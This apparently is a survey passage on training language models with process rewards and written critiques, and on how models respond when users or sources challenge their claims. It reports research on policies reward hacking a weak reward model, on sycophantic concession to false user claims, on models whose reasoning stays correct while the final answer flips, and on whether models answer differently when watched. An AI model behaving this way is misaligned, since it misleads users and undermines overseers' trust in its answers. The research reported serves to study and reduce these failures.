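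Some scorers write a justification before they give a verdict. *GPRM* (2026) collects results for finding the first error, in which one such scorer, the 7-billion-parameter R-PRM, scored 70.4, compared with 42.1 for an earlier scorer of the same size that returns only numbers. Zhang and colleagues' scorer also returns only numbers but scored 73.5, so cleaner labels can help as much as written reasons. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reward models that generate text perform better on unfamiliar data.

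*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) examined models that compare two answers and write a critique, and found that they often chose the right answer but gave a flawed critique. This happened at rates from 26 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 44 per cent for a smaller specialised model. The paper counted a critique as flawed if it differed from what human critics wrote, so some of these critiques may have raised a different but genuine fault. When similar models solved problems from MATH, they very rarely gave bad reasoning for a right answer, which suggests that newer models make fewer of the errors that *ProcessBench* found in solutions to those problems.

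*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) found that scorers often give high marks to plausible but wrong steps, whether or not they give written reasons. This is partly because training data such as PRM800K contain far more correct steps than incorrect ones, so approval is the safer guess.

### The first error and the error that shows

Suppose a solver has to find every x for which x² = 3x. She divides both sides by x, gets x = 3, and concludes that the equation has only one solution. The conclusion is obviously wrong because x = 0 also works. Her mistake was dividing by x, which looks routine but assumes that x isn't 0. A checker who stops at the first line that looks wrong may mark the conclusion as the error and miss the division.

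Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, designed a method for such cases. For each step, a language model checks whether the earlier steps support it and whether it can support the next one. If a step passes the first check and fails the second, the model breaks that part of the reasoning into smaller pieces and checks again. It then lists at most five possible sources of the error, rewrites each in turn, and checks whether that removes the error. In the example, replacing "x = 3" with "x = 0 or x = 3" would remove the basis for the false conclusion.

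The benefit grew with the length of the reasoning. On an artificial task in which a solver repeatedly adds up a triangle of numbers, the method scored 98.4 at the shallowest depth, compared with 99.4 for a method that checks forwards only. At the greatest depth, it scored 56.5 and the forwards-only method scored 46.6. On medical reasoning with errors added on purpose, one model's rate of finding the first error rose from 27.6 to 40.0 per cent, but its rate of accepting sound solutions fell from 81.8 to 71.1 per cent. On grade-school problems the gains were small, and one model did not improve.

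Of the methods here, checking a step by what it supports comes closest to treating the solver as bound by what follows from a claim. Rollouts also look ahead, but to what the completer is likely to write next, and a good completer may restore x = 0 without comment. Still, checking what a step supports doesn't require the solver to accept the consequence or withdraw the step. A second model does the rewriting, and the result need not be shown to the solver.

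### Is a model committed to its working?

All these methods judge what a model writes. Uesato and colleagues caution that written reasoning need not represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which may take place in the network's activations. If "there are 2 days in a day" played no part in producing the answer 12, it may seem odd to hold the model responsible for that statement.

One reply is that speakers are committed to what they say, whatever went on in their heads. The woman in the office may give the timetable as her reason for saying that the train leaves at six, when really she is going by habit. She is still committed to the claim about the timetable, and a colleague who finds a different time there can fault it. Entitlement works the same way when others can inspect the reasons. If a mathematician guesses a theorem and then writes a valid proof, the proof supports the theorem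 even though it didn't lead her there. MacFarlane's Jill reasons the same way when she accepts the apple's colour as support for Tom's claim that it is ripe.

The reply works only for steps that the speaker puts forward, and much written reasoning is closer to rough work. In one of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's solutions, the model writes "Wait, wait" and goes back to the original equation. A person who crosses out a line in her notebook hasn't asserted it. DeepSeek made a similar distinction in its later training on general requests, judging helpfulness from the final summary alone but harmlessness from the reasoning as well. Labelling the first error ignores this difference and can penalise a model for a mistake it corrects two lines later, even though a responsible speaker should take back mistakes. But if a tutoring program shows a student the steps as an explanation, it offers them as reasons,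 and a false one misleads her however the program found the answer.

A second limit is that good steps may not show how well a model will do on the next problem. Suppose a student copies her answers from a neighbour and invents convincing working. Each valid line deserves its mark, but an examiner would be wrong to conclude that she can solve such problems alone. Similarly, training on step scores could improve the working a model writes without improving how it finds answers. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, the model that imitated people's solutions had a little over half the trace error of the model trained on final answers, but got only about one more answer in a hundred right. This doesn't prove that the steps had no effect on the answers, since the checkers looked only at solutions with right answers. A more direct test would be to change a step in the middle of a solution and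 let the model continue. If the answer stays the same when it should change, a reader can still hold the model to the step as written, but sound-looking working is no reason to trust the model more on the next problem.

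## Experiments that train models on written critiques

If a model solves x² = 3x by dividing both sides by x, a step label can mark the division as a mistake, and a written critique can also explain why. But training either raises a score or makes chosen text more probable. A critique is neither a score nor text the model should write in its answer, so developers have to convert it into one or the other.

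Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed ways to train models on written critiques and ordered them by how much of the critique they keep. For example, a critique might point out that argon, not carbon dioxide, is the third most common gas in dry air. Some methods show the model the whole comment during training. Others use it only to decide which answers the model should imitate. Process supervision reduces the comment to a score for one step, and preference training records only which of two answers was better.

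### Imitating the revision

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, made an early attempt to train on criticism written by people, with summaries as the task. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) develops the method under the name imitation learning from language feedback:

1. The model writes a draft summary.
2. A person writes down what is wrong with it.
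3. The model reads the source text, its draft and the criticism, and writes several revisions.
4. The developers select the revision that takes in most of the criticism.
5. They fine-tune the model to write that revision from the source text alone.

They then repeat the cycle with the improved model. The critic doesn't have to write a good summary, and nobody has to supply criticism after training.

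In the last step, the model trains on its revised answer without the criticism. If it had written that carbon dioxide was the third most abundant gas in dry air and then revised this to argon, it would train on a passage that gives argon as third. That passage could have come from an encyclopedia, since nothing in it shows that the model first made a different claim and had to retract it.

The 2023 paper interprets the method as Bayesian inference, with the criticism as evidence about which outputs are good. Jeon and colleagues treated a person's remark to a robot in much the same way. The efficiency hypothesis requires only that the criticism be evidence of this kind.

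### Learning to do without the critique

People usually want a good answer on the first attempt. Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on conversations with critiques mostly taught a model to use a critique when it had one, and did little to improve its first attempts. They designed two methods for improving first attempts, which they call RL from Text Feedback. In their experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did the tasks and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the critiques.

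One remedy trains the model to match its own second attempt. The model tries a problem x, reads a critique and tries again. Training then makes the second attempt more or less probable as a response to x alone, in proportion to

A_i = R(x, y′_i) − (1/N) Σ_j R(x, y_j)

Here y_j is the jth of N first attempts at the problem, y′_i is the second attempt that followed y_i, and R is the reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight first attempts are right and all eight second attempts are right, every A_i is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. It is more usual to subtract the average reward of the second attempts, but that average is 1 here, so every A_i would be zero. The model would then learn nothing from the critiques, even though every second attempt was right.

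In theory, each second attempt should also carry a weight to correct for the model being more likely to write it after seeing the critique. This correction multiplies across tokens, so if the critique made each of 100 tokens 5 per cent more likely, the total correction would be a factor of about 130. Song and colleagues found that these weights made training unstable, so they omitted them and accepted some bias.

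The other remedy trains the model to predict the critique. Given the problem x and its own attempt y, the model is penalized by −log p(c | x, y), which is smaller when it gives higher probability to the critique c that the judge wrote. Song and colleagues use this penalty alongside the ordinary reward. Their argument is that a model that rarely succeeds rarely receives a reward. On one of their puzzles, the untrained model was right about once in a thousand attempts, but each failure could still come with a critique to learn from.

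The table shows the quality of first attempts, made without any critique. The story scores are out of ten.

| Task | Before training | Reward only | Critiques in conversation, ordinary training | Matching the second attempt | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzle) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
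| Shortest Path (puzzle) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, after DeepMath training | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Ordinary training on conversations generally leaves first attempts unchanged, but Binary Matrix is an exception. Both remedies helped much less in mathematics than on the puzzles.

As a control, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence that told the model only whether its previous answer was correct. Training the model to match its second attempt then worked less well, both on Knights and Knaves and in mathematics, so a verdict and another try cannot explain the whole gain. However, the judge was about thirty times the size of the model it criticised, so some of the improvement may have come from a stronger solver's hints. Such hints would help the model whether or not the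 critiques held it responsible for what it had said.

### Training a model to respond to criticism

*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training a model to make better use of criticism during a conversation, called RL with Language Feedback. A student model attempts a problem. If an automatic check finds the answer wrong, a teacher model that can see the solution explains the mistake without giving the solution away, and the student tries again. The student receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the right answer within a set number of turns, and 0 otherwise. The teacher can be a copy of the student, because it needs access to the solution but not greater ability. In a check of existing models, teachers revealed the solution in about 0.3 per cent of cases.

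Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained this way on mathematics alone, then tested with a teacher on other subjects. Its score rose from 42 to 56 per cent on a set of linguistic puzzles, and from 33.3 to 37.0 per cent on competitive programming. The same model trained only on single attempts gained almost nothing on these tests. On ten further tasks without a teacher, such as Wordle and solving a maze, the average rose from 46.9 to 51.7, although performance on one code-editing test fell.

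One example shows what the training changed. The task is to find how the solution of a differential equation behaves as z grows large, and the model answers −1/z. The teacher suggests that the mistake was to assume that the solution is small for large z. Without the new training, the model keeps its answer and replies that the teacher's argument leaves out a term in the equation. The teacher then substitutes −1/z into the equation and objects to a leftover term, −2/z³. The model repeats its answer with no reasoning. The trained model, after different hints, reaches the reference answer, 1 + 1/√z.

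Klissarov and colleagues describe the untrained model as lacking plasticity, and its final reply looks like a refusal to engage. Its earlier reply, though, was a defence of its answer, and that defence was partly justified. Substituting −1/z into the equation makes the largest terms, those in 1/z², cancel. The leftover −2/z³ becomes negligible beside them as z grows, so it does not rule out −1/z as the leading behaviour. A speaker who knows that her answer survives an objection is entitled to keep it, even if it later turns out to be wrong for another reason. The reference answer also makes the largest terms cancel, so some further condition must decide between the two, and neither of the published hints to the untrained model states it.

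In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on much the same kind of conversation. The term "social meta-learning" comes from the study of children and means learning how to learn from other people. After training on four-turn conversations, the model kept benefiting from criticism for ten turns in tests. Training on mathematics improved its use of criticism in programming, and vice versa. A stronger teacher gave more useful help during tests but made little difference when used for training.

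They also tested models on problems whose details a user reveals one at a time. The untrained model solved 92.0 per cent of the mathematics problems when given the full statement and 62.7 per cent when given the details gradually. Social meta-learning raised the second figure to 69.9 per cent, whereas reinforcement learning on single attempts raised it only to 63.7 per cent.

The model still seldom asked for what it was missing, so Cook and colleagues added an earlier stage of training that replaced some of its wrong answers with questions. A copy of the model wrote these questions while looking at the solution, to make them useful. After both stages, the model was more than five times as likely to ask for clarification and made far fewer premature attempts. This matters for responsibility because someone who doesn't yet know which day a colleague is travelling isn't entitled to say when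 the train leaves, and she does better to ask than to guess and apologise later.

### Predicting a critique and anticipating an objection

Klissarov and colleagues also trained a student to predict the teacher's turns without seeing the solution. The student could then criticise its own attempt and try again, and it did better this way than with a real teacher that had the solution. Song and colleagues' model could also criticise itself, though the improvement levelled off after a few rounds.

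Careful speakers do something similar. Before the woman in the office says that the train leaves at six, she may expect somebody to mention the engineering works. She can check the dates of the works first, say "probably six", or prepare a reply.

But in Song and colleagues' training, the model predicts the critique after completing its answer, and the penalty for a bad prediction does not directly adjust that answer. First attempts improve only because the same weights produce both answers and critiques. The woman, by contrast, decides what to say based on the objection she expects.

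She can also decide that the objection is mistaken. If she knows her colleague has the wrong week, she can predict what he will say and still stand by six o'clock. Training a model to predict critiques rewards it only for matching the critic's words. If a judge keeps objecting to a valid shortcut in algebra, the model will reduce its penalty by learning to produce that objection, whether or not it also learns that the shortcut is valid.

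### Criticism where there is no answer key

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied tasks that have no final answer to check, where an expert can judge an output but doesn't have time to judge hundreds of thousands. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for AI safety experiments, using a stronger language model in place of the human expert.

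Ye and Benton train the policy against a weaker reward model, which takes little compute to run. This eventually leads to reward hacking, so they collect new written judgements from the expert during training and use them to update the reward model. They measure success as the share of the possible improvement that a method recovers, where 100 per cent is the performance the policy reaches when the expert scores every output.

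For the stories, a reward model trained to reproduce the expert's full written judgements recovered all of the improvement with a third of the expert's work, and about 80 per cent with up to a twentieth. A reward model trained on the expert's comments without the scores also recovered about 80 per cent. One trained on the scores without the comments did much worse, even though it had as much data as the version that required the most expert work. After each update, the policy began to exploit this scores-only reward model within 200 training steps.

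This is good evidence that the comments contain information the scores leave out. However, the score-only model returned a number directly, while the others wrote out their reasons before grading, which could by itself make a grader harder to fool. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

The researchers also put the expert's views into written rubrics. A strong model compared the expert's judgements of ten stories with the weak grader's and wrote instructions for grading better. With about 3,000 expert judgements, rubrics recovered up to 35 per cent of the improvement in stories, and rewriting them later in training hardly helped. For the research plans they also recovered about 35 per cent, which was no better than the 39 per cent from the weak grader with its original instructions. A general rubric can include a check for whether a plan has a control group, but it cannot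 identify a flaw specific to one plan, such as a control group that saw the same prompts as the treatment group.

In all these versions, the expert's comments improve the judge's scoring, but the policy receives only the score.

### Does the content of the criticism matter?

A model's second answer may be better than its first even if the critique in between was useless. A more informative test therefore compares revisions made after a relevant critique with revisions made after one that doesn't fit the answer.

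Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, had Qwen3-8B revise the same writing-test drafts, which scored 72.33 on average, under four conditions. The revisions gained 0.97 points with no critique, 1.01 with a generic critique, 0.55 with a trained critic's critique of a different draft, and 2.78 with the same critic's critique of the draft being revised. About a third of that last gain would have come from revising without a critique, and nearly all the rest depended on the critique being about the right draft. These figures measure revision before any weights changed.

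*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* makes a similar comparison in training, with a less clear-cut result.

The 2026 paper starts from a method in which a small student model writes a solution and a larger teacher model supplies its probabilities for each next token. This works badly once the student has made a mistake. On problems the teacher could usually solve, its success rate fell from 82 to 29 per cent as it took over at later points in the student's wrong solutions, often because it continued to the student's wrong answer. The teacher could still point out mistakes when asked. In the new method, CriticOPD, the teacher first lists the errors, and the student rewrites its solution from the last error onward. The teacher then scores the rewrite with the critique in view, while the student trains on the rewrite without seeing the critique.

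A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained with the original method averaged 50.1 per cent on six mathematics tests. The table shows CriticOPD's results with different feedback, each from one training run.

| Feedback the student saw while rewriting | Average score |
|---|---|
| Critique and correct answer | 54.6% |
| Critique only | 53.7% |
| Generic feedback | 53.1% |
| Correct answer only | 48.7% |

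Replacing the critiques with generic feedback kept about two thirds of the gain. The rewrites apparently still began where the critic had located the last error, so the student may have benefited from the critic's judgement without reading the critique. Giving the student only the correct answer did more harm than good. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* suggests that the student learned to state answers without the reasoning that leads to them, which in Brandom's terms is learning to make claims without being entitled to them.

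Several related methods use a model as its own teacher. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives the model feedback, such as an error message from a program, and then trains it to make the same predictions without the feedback. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared different kinds of feedback for the teacher. Training with a critique that followed the steps of the model's own attempt scored 5.27 points higher than training with a reference solution, and 16.11 points higher than training on a right-or-wrong reward.

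Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, measured how a teacher's predictions change at the sentence where a solution first goes wrong when the teacher is shown a reference solution or a critique. They subtracted the change produced by a critique of some other problem, to isolate the effect of the matching content, and expressed the result in standard deviations of the changes at earlier, correct sentences. On logic puzzles, a reference solution moved the predictions at the error no more than elsewhere (−0.17) and slightly raised the probability of the student's wrong words (+0.11). A critique by a strong model moved the predictions at the error by 0.75 and lowered the probability of the wrong words by 0.62. The critic had seen the same reference solution as the teacher, but it had also found the mistake.

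Each critique quoted a sentence from the solution and gave a reason it was wrong. When Maniparambil and colleagues supplied each part alone, the quotation did more to focus the change on the error, while the reason did more to lower the probability the teacher assigned to the student's wrong words.

So the gains depend partly on what the criticism says. A second attempt also helps by itself, as does knowing where to start again. Critiques don't guarantee a gain. In the CriticOPD experiments, both student models ended up slightly worse after training with *Critique-GRPO*, which was included for comparison. None of these experiments trained a model on deliberately wrong critiques, as Li and colleagues did with labels on single tokens.

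### Critics that cite principles and critics trained for the job

The critic in Constitutional AI, which the company Anthropic introduced in 2022, is a language model, like most of the critics so far. People write a list of principles, and the model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers. Developers then fine-tune the model on the revisions. They also have a model choose between answers according to the principles, and train on those preferences.

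A critique that cites a principle gives a reason that others can examine. If a model has told a user how to get into a neighbour's house, the critique can cite a principle against helping with burglary, and somebody could reply that the user was locked out of her own house. But a model can break that principle by giving accurate instructions. To hold the model to its claims, the list of principles would need one about claims, such as a principle against stating something as fact when the answer gives no grounds for it.

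A model that criticizes its own writing can also miss its own mistakes. One that wrongly ranks carbon dioxide as the third most common gas will probably approve that claim when it rereads it. Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, and that separately trained critics do better. One of these is CriticGPT, which finds bugs in code.

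Developers who train a critic have to decide what makes a critique good. *Critique-RL* (2025) rewards critics both for judging correctly whether an answer is right and for helping the writer improve it, and finds that critics need both rewards. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* instead rewards critiques for resembling those that people wrote. This reward stopped rising or fell late in training when there was no added check that the critic had picked the better answer.

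Kim and colleagues argue that a critique's usefulness depends on the model that has to act on it. A judge rated critiques from larger critics more highly, but the revisions hardly improved. Kim and colleagues train their own critic with a reward from a judge that reads the draft, critique and revision together. The reward depends on whether the weakness was real, whether the writing model followed the advice, whether the weak point improved, and whether the result still fits the task. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained this way produced better training data than an untrained 120-billion-parameter critic. The writing model also gained more from a critic trained for it (3.63 points) than from critics trained for other models (2.75 and 2.29 points).

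This is a sensible way to train a writing coach, but it rewards critiques for being useful rather than for being right. A colleague who tells the woman that her timetable is out of date has made a good objection, even if she has no way of finding a new one. Kim and colleagues' judge would give him little credit, because nothing improved. At the end of their procedure, the writer trains on pairs in which the revision counts as better than the draft, so the critique has become an ordinary preference comparison.

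### Faults that critics invent

The CriticOPD experiments also tested how reliable such critics are. The teacher listed errors in unfinished solutions that were leading to a wrong answer, without seeing the right one. A second model, which could see the right answer, accepted between 73 and 81 per cent of these errors, so by that count the teacher invented about one in four or five. The accepted errors include repetitions and consequences of earlier errors, and the second model may have misjudged some of them.

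Critics also misquote the solutions they criticise. Maniparambil and colleagues asked critics to quote each faulty sentence exactly. At least 95 per cent of a strong critic's quotations appeared word for word in the solution. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model criticised its own solutions, between 23 and 36 per cent of its quotations were not exact. Often it had only paraphrased, but a misquotation may attribute to the speaker a commitment the speaker never made. The small model also seldom found the real mistake. It quoted something within five sentences of a known error in about a fifth of the wrong solutions, compared with about three fifths for the strong critic.

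A critic can be right that an answer is wrong and still invent the reason. In one experiment in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026), a model criticises its own failed answers to multiple-choice science questions. It is given only the letter of the correct option, so it has to work out where its reasoning went wrong, and it can't use the letter to check whether its explanation is true. The teacher who objected to −2/z³ had more information and still gave a poor reason for rejecting the answer.

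### When nobody can answer the critic

If a fifth of a critic's objections are mistaken, Wanderer's condition that a challenge can itself be challenged matters in practice. The methods differ in what happens to a model that resists a mistaken critique.

| Method | Does the model in training read the critique? | What training favours | Effect of a mistaken critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating revisions | Yes, while revising | The revision that takes in most of the criticism | Developers will tend to reject a revision that resists it |
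| Matching the second attempt | Yes, before the second attempt | A second attempt with a high reward | Resisting costs nothing if the answer is right |
| Predicting the critique | Only as text to predict | The critic's own words | The model learns to repeat the mistake |
| RL with Language Feedback, social meta-learning | Yes, in conversation | A right answer within the turn limit | Resisting costs nothing if the answer is right |
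| Updating a reward model | No | A high score from the reward model | The mistake may affect later scores |

An answer key gives some protection against bad critiques, because a model that ignores bad advice and answers correctly isn't penalized. But the key doesn't correct the critic, who may give the same advice again. Stories and research plans have no answer key, so the decision of the critic or a judge is final.

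The critiques themselves do well on the six tests. They often identify a claim and what is wrong with it, although a complaint that a story drags identifies neither. Some also hold the model to what follows from its claim. The teacher did this by putting −1/z back into the equation, though the consequence turned out to be harmless.

Developers make less impressive use of the critiques. None of these methods changes what anyone may rely on the model for. In the conversational methods, a wrong answer keeps the problem open, but only until the conversation ends. These methods do require the student to respond to the critique, since the teacher addresses the student and a student that doesn't improve gets no reward, but the response has to be a new solution. In Klissarov and colleagues' method, the teacher comments only after the automatic check has rejected the student's answer, so the student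 never receives an objection to a right answer and never gets the chance to defend one successfully.

They acknowledge that teaching a model to use criticism better might also encourage it to give in too easily. Training would be harder if the teacher sometimes objected to right answers, because to earn its reward the student would have to judge whether each objection was valid.

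## How models respond when a claim is challenged

In Klissarov and colleagues' training, the teacher objected only to wrong answers. Users also object to right ones, so a trained model should sometimes give up its claim and sometimes defend it. A conversation also meets Wanderer's condition that a challenge must reach the speaker, because the model receives the user's objection before it replies. Researchers can therefore observe uptake, meaning what a model does with a challenge.

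### When the criticism is accurate

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models near-ideal criticism in *Feedback Friction*. When a solver model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini compared the attempt with the correct answer, and with a full solution if there was one, and explained the mistake. A filter removed the final answer from the explanation. The solver then tried again, up to ten times, with access to its earlier attempts and all the criticism.

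The solvers were two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three Llama models. Their accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below that of a hypothetical solver that used all the feedback. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best models finished 15 to 25 per cent short of that level. Another model classified the errors that the two Claude versions never fixed on four of the tests. It attributed 63 to 100 per cent of them to the solver's failure to use clear, accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faulty feedback.

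The content of the criticism mattered. Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3 per cent on AIME with detailed explanations, 26.7 percentage points more than when the feedback only marked its answer wrong. But on multiple-choice questions, solvers often returned to the same one or two options after these had been marked wrong. With four options, a solver that never repeated a rejected answer would reach the right one by its fourth attempt. In Brandom's terms, the solvers that returned to rejected options repeated claims after losing their entitlement to them.

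Some of this "feedback resistance", as Jiang and colleagues call it, may be inability rather than refusal. On multiplication problems with unfamiliar rules, no model got more than 20 per cent right after ten rounds. A student who accepts that she carried a digit wrongly may still get the next sum wrong. The solvers' confidence, the familiarity of the topic and the number of reasoning steps did not explain the failures, and different models got stuck on different questions. The models date from early 2025, and training of the kind that Cook and colleagues designed can improve how well models use feedback.

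*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions that models made with and without seeing the user's feedback. On naturalistic examples, a large model resolved the user's complaint 89 per cent of the time when it saw the feedback and 70 per cent of the time when it didn't. For a small model, the figures were 53 and 26 per cent. The feedback helped both models, but the large one would have fixed most of the problems if the user had simply asked it to try again.

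### When the user gives no reason

Many users challenge an answer without saying what is wrong with it. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open models four-option questions on general knowledge, from the MMLU test, and on science, from the ARC test. Lee replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and measured how often the models abandoned right answers and how often they corrected wrong ones.

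| Model and test | Longest reply allowed (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

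Qwen3-4B corrected more than three times as many of its wrong answers when it had room to reason as when it did not. The challenge was the same in both cases, so a simple tendency to back down when asked "Are you sure?" cannot explain the difference.

Whether such challenges help overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is its initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, then accuracy changes by

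(1 − a)c − ak

so a challenge helps when a is below c/(c + k). For OLMo-2 on the science questions, this break-even point is 74.2 per cent. The model started at 76.6 per cent, so it had slightly too many right answers to lose.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found much less self-correction when models had to recall short facts and answer briefly. Tran tested the effect of challenging an answer separately from that of supplying a replacement. Of 81 factual errors that Qwen2.5-7B repeated when asked again, further requests corrected two and a fresh conversation corrected none. Stating the correct answer corrected between 75 and 95 per cent, depending on the wording. But models also adopted plausible wrong answers that users supplied, and saying only "I think that's wrong" made models waver on right answers without correcting wrong ones.

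The two results are compatible because a model can redo a calculation or reconsider four options, but it can't produce a name it never learned by thinking longer. If the user supplies the name, the model's new claim depends on the user being right. That may be good enough when the user is a colleague who has just checked the timetable, but if the colleague hasn't checked, the model may repeat their mistake.

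### When the user asserts something false

Models often go along with users at the expense of accuracy, a tendency known as sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested for it in GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took questions that each model answered correctly and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong option, attributed either to the user or to a neutral third party, an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool.

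All four models followed false claims from sources other than the user, and credible sources influenced them far more than the user did. When Shapira and colleagues told the models what percentage of previous questions a source had answered correctly, the models followed that source more often as the percentage rose. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. This is roughly how a scorekeeper treats testimony. However, the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

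Models that resisted users more also tended to ignore credible sources more. In a further test, half of the suggestions were false and the other half corrected a mistake the model had made. Opus 5 adopted suggestions from users 21 per cent of the time and from credible sources 27 per cent of the time. Sonnet 5 adopted suggestions from users 78 per cent of the time and from credible sources 98 per cent of the time. A test that used only false suggestions from users would favour Opus 5, but it also rejected many corrections from sources it had reason to trust. Instructing a given model not to be sycophantic lowered both of its rates, although the instructions mentioned only the user.

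A bad argument can be more persuasive than a bare assertion. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) presented wrong suggestions in three ways. Performance fell by 34 per cent on average when the suggestion came with a justification that another model had written in a genuine but failed attempt at the exercise, compared with 11 and 7 per cent in the other two conditions. Like people, a model that responds to reasons is open to this kind of error.

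Long conversations can lead models to abandon even very secure claims. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) put models through scripted 20-turn dialogues that raised sceptical doubts without offering evidence against the claim in question. The models defended their claims at first, but some lines of questioning led them to reject elementary arithmetic. They often withdrew a claim when shown that something else they had said implied the opposite. Noticing the conflict is good scorekeeping, but a person who has said that two and two make four and then agreed to a clever premise that implies otherwise should give up the premise.

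### Tracking reasons or agreeing out of habit

When a user objects and the model replies, "You're right, it's 1778," the reply alone doesn't show whether the model weighed the objection or just tends to agree. Researchers can learn more by changing only the reasons given in the challenge, as Shapira and colleagues did with the track records. If a model followed a source with a poor record as often as one with an excellent record, it would not be tracking how well the source supports the claim.

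Researchers also tested whether models agree with users to please them. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would, and in both cases that its score depended only on accuracy. The user's false claim had a similar effect in both conditions, so the models were probably not adjusting their answers to please whoever was watching. The test can't rule out that the models had learned to agree with users as a habit, and did so even when the user wouldn't see the answer.

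Experiments on the weights of smaller models suggest that the two explanations are not fully separate. Shapira and colleagues used examples of sycophancy to select 1,000 weights out of billions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and set them to zero. The models then gave in to users less often, but they also responded less to experts, reference works and tools, even when these corrected a real mistake. Their general abilities stayed largely intact. When the researchers selected weights again using only examples with credible sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85 per cent, so sycophancy and responsiveness to credible sources depend on only some of the same weights.

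Models sometimes change their answer without changing their assessment of which answer is right. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that when strong reasoning models gave in to pushback, their written reasoning most often stayed correct and still concluded in favour of the right option, but their final answer switched to a wrong one. Tran found something similar by asking Qwen2.5-7B whether its current answer was true. After a user talked it out of a right answer, the probability it gave to "true" was 0.85 lower on average.

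These models seem to concede without being persuaded. Speakers are committed to what they say, whatever they privately think, so the final answer is enough to show what a model has claimed. But a developer who wants to fix the problem also needs to know whether the model was misled or merely conceded, and the final answer doesn't show that.

### Whether the consequences go too

*Honest but Wrong* (2026) defines retraction for a speaker who was honest but mistaken. If she now disbelieves what she said and thinks her listener still finds it credible, she retracts it by denying it to that listener. If she only stops repeating it, she lets the listener go on believing it. The judge in Prasad and colleagues' system accepts a retraction as substantive only if it states exactly which part of the claim the model is withdrawing, so "that was wrong" does not pass.

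MacFarlane's Jill withdraws her claim and also removes whatever depended on it. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do the same with their own assumptions. In its example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes this is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a launch failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the upbeat tone it had chosen for the board.

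Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were tested on about 300 tasks of this kind in writing, planning and coding, with Gemini 2.5 Pro judging the results. In coding, the models acknowledged the correction 93.5 per cent of the time but revised their work to match it only 86.4 per cent of the time. In writing, they revised more often (94.3 per cent) than they acknowledged (84.0 per cent). The coding results also had the most traces of the abandoned assumption. This makes sense because a programmer who learns that dates will arrive in a different format may have to change every function that reads them, whereas a writer can often fix a single sentence.

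In a small further test, telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again removed all measured traces of them and raised the success rate from 17.5 to 27.5 per cent. Lin and colleagues caution that the order in which a model receives information may explain some of their results. Their tasks also concern a model's assumptions about what the user wants, which it may never have stated.

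Logic problems give a cleaner test because the effect of a change is known in advance. *DeltaLogic* (2026) slightly edits a problem's premises after the model has answered. Some small models kept a conclusion that no longer followed, and others gave up a conclusion that the edit did not affect. Models that reasoned well from fixed premises were not reliably good at revising their conclusions. *DERELAB* (2026) also found that models' earlier beliefs biased them when new evidence conflicted with those beliefs.

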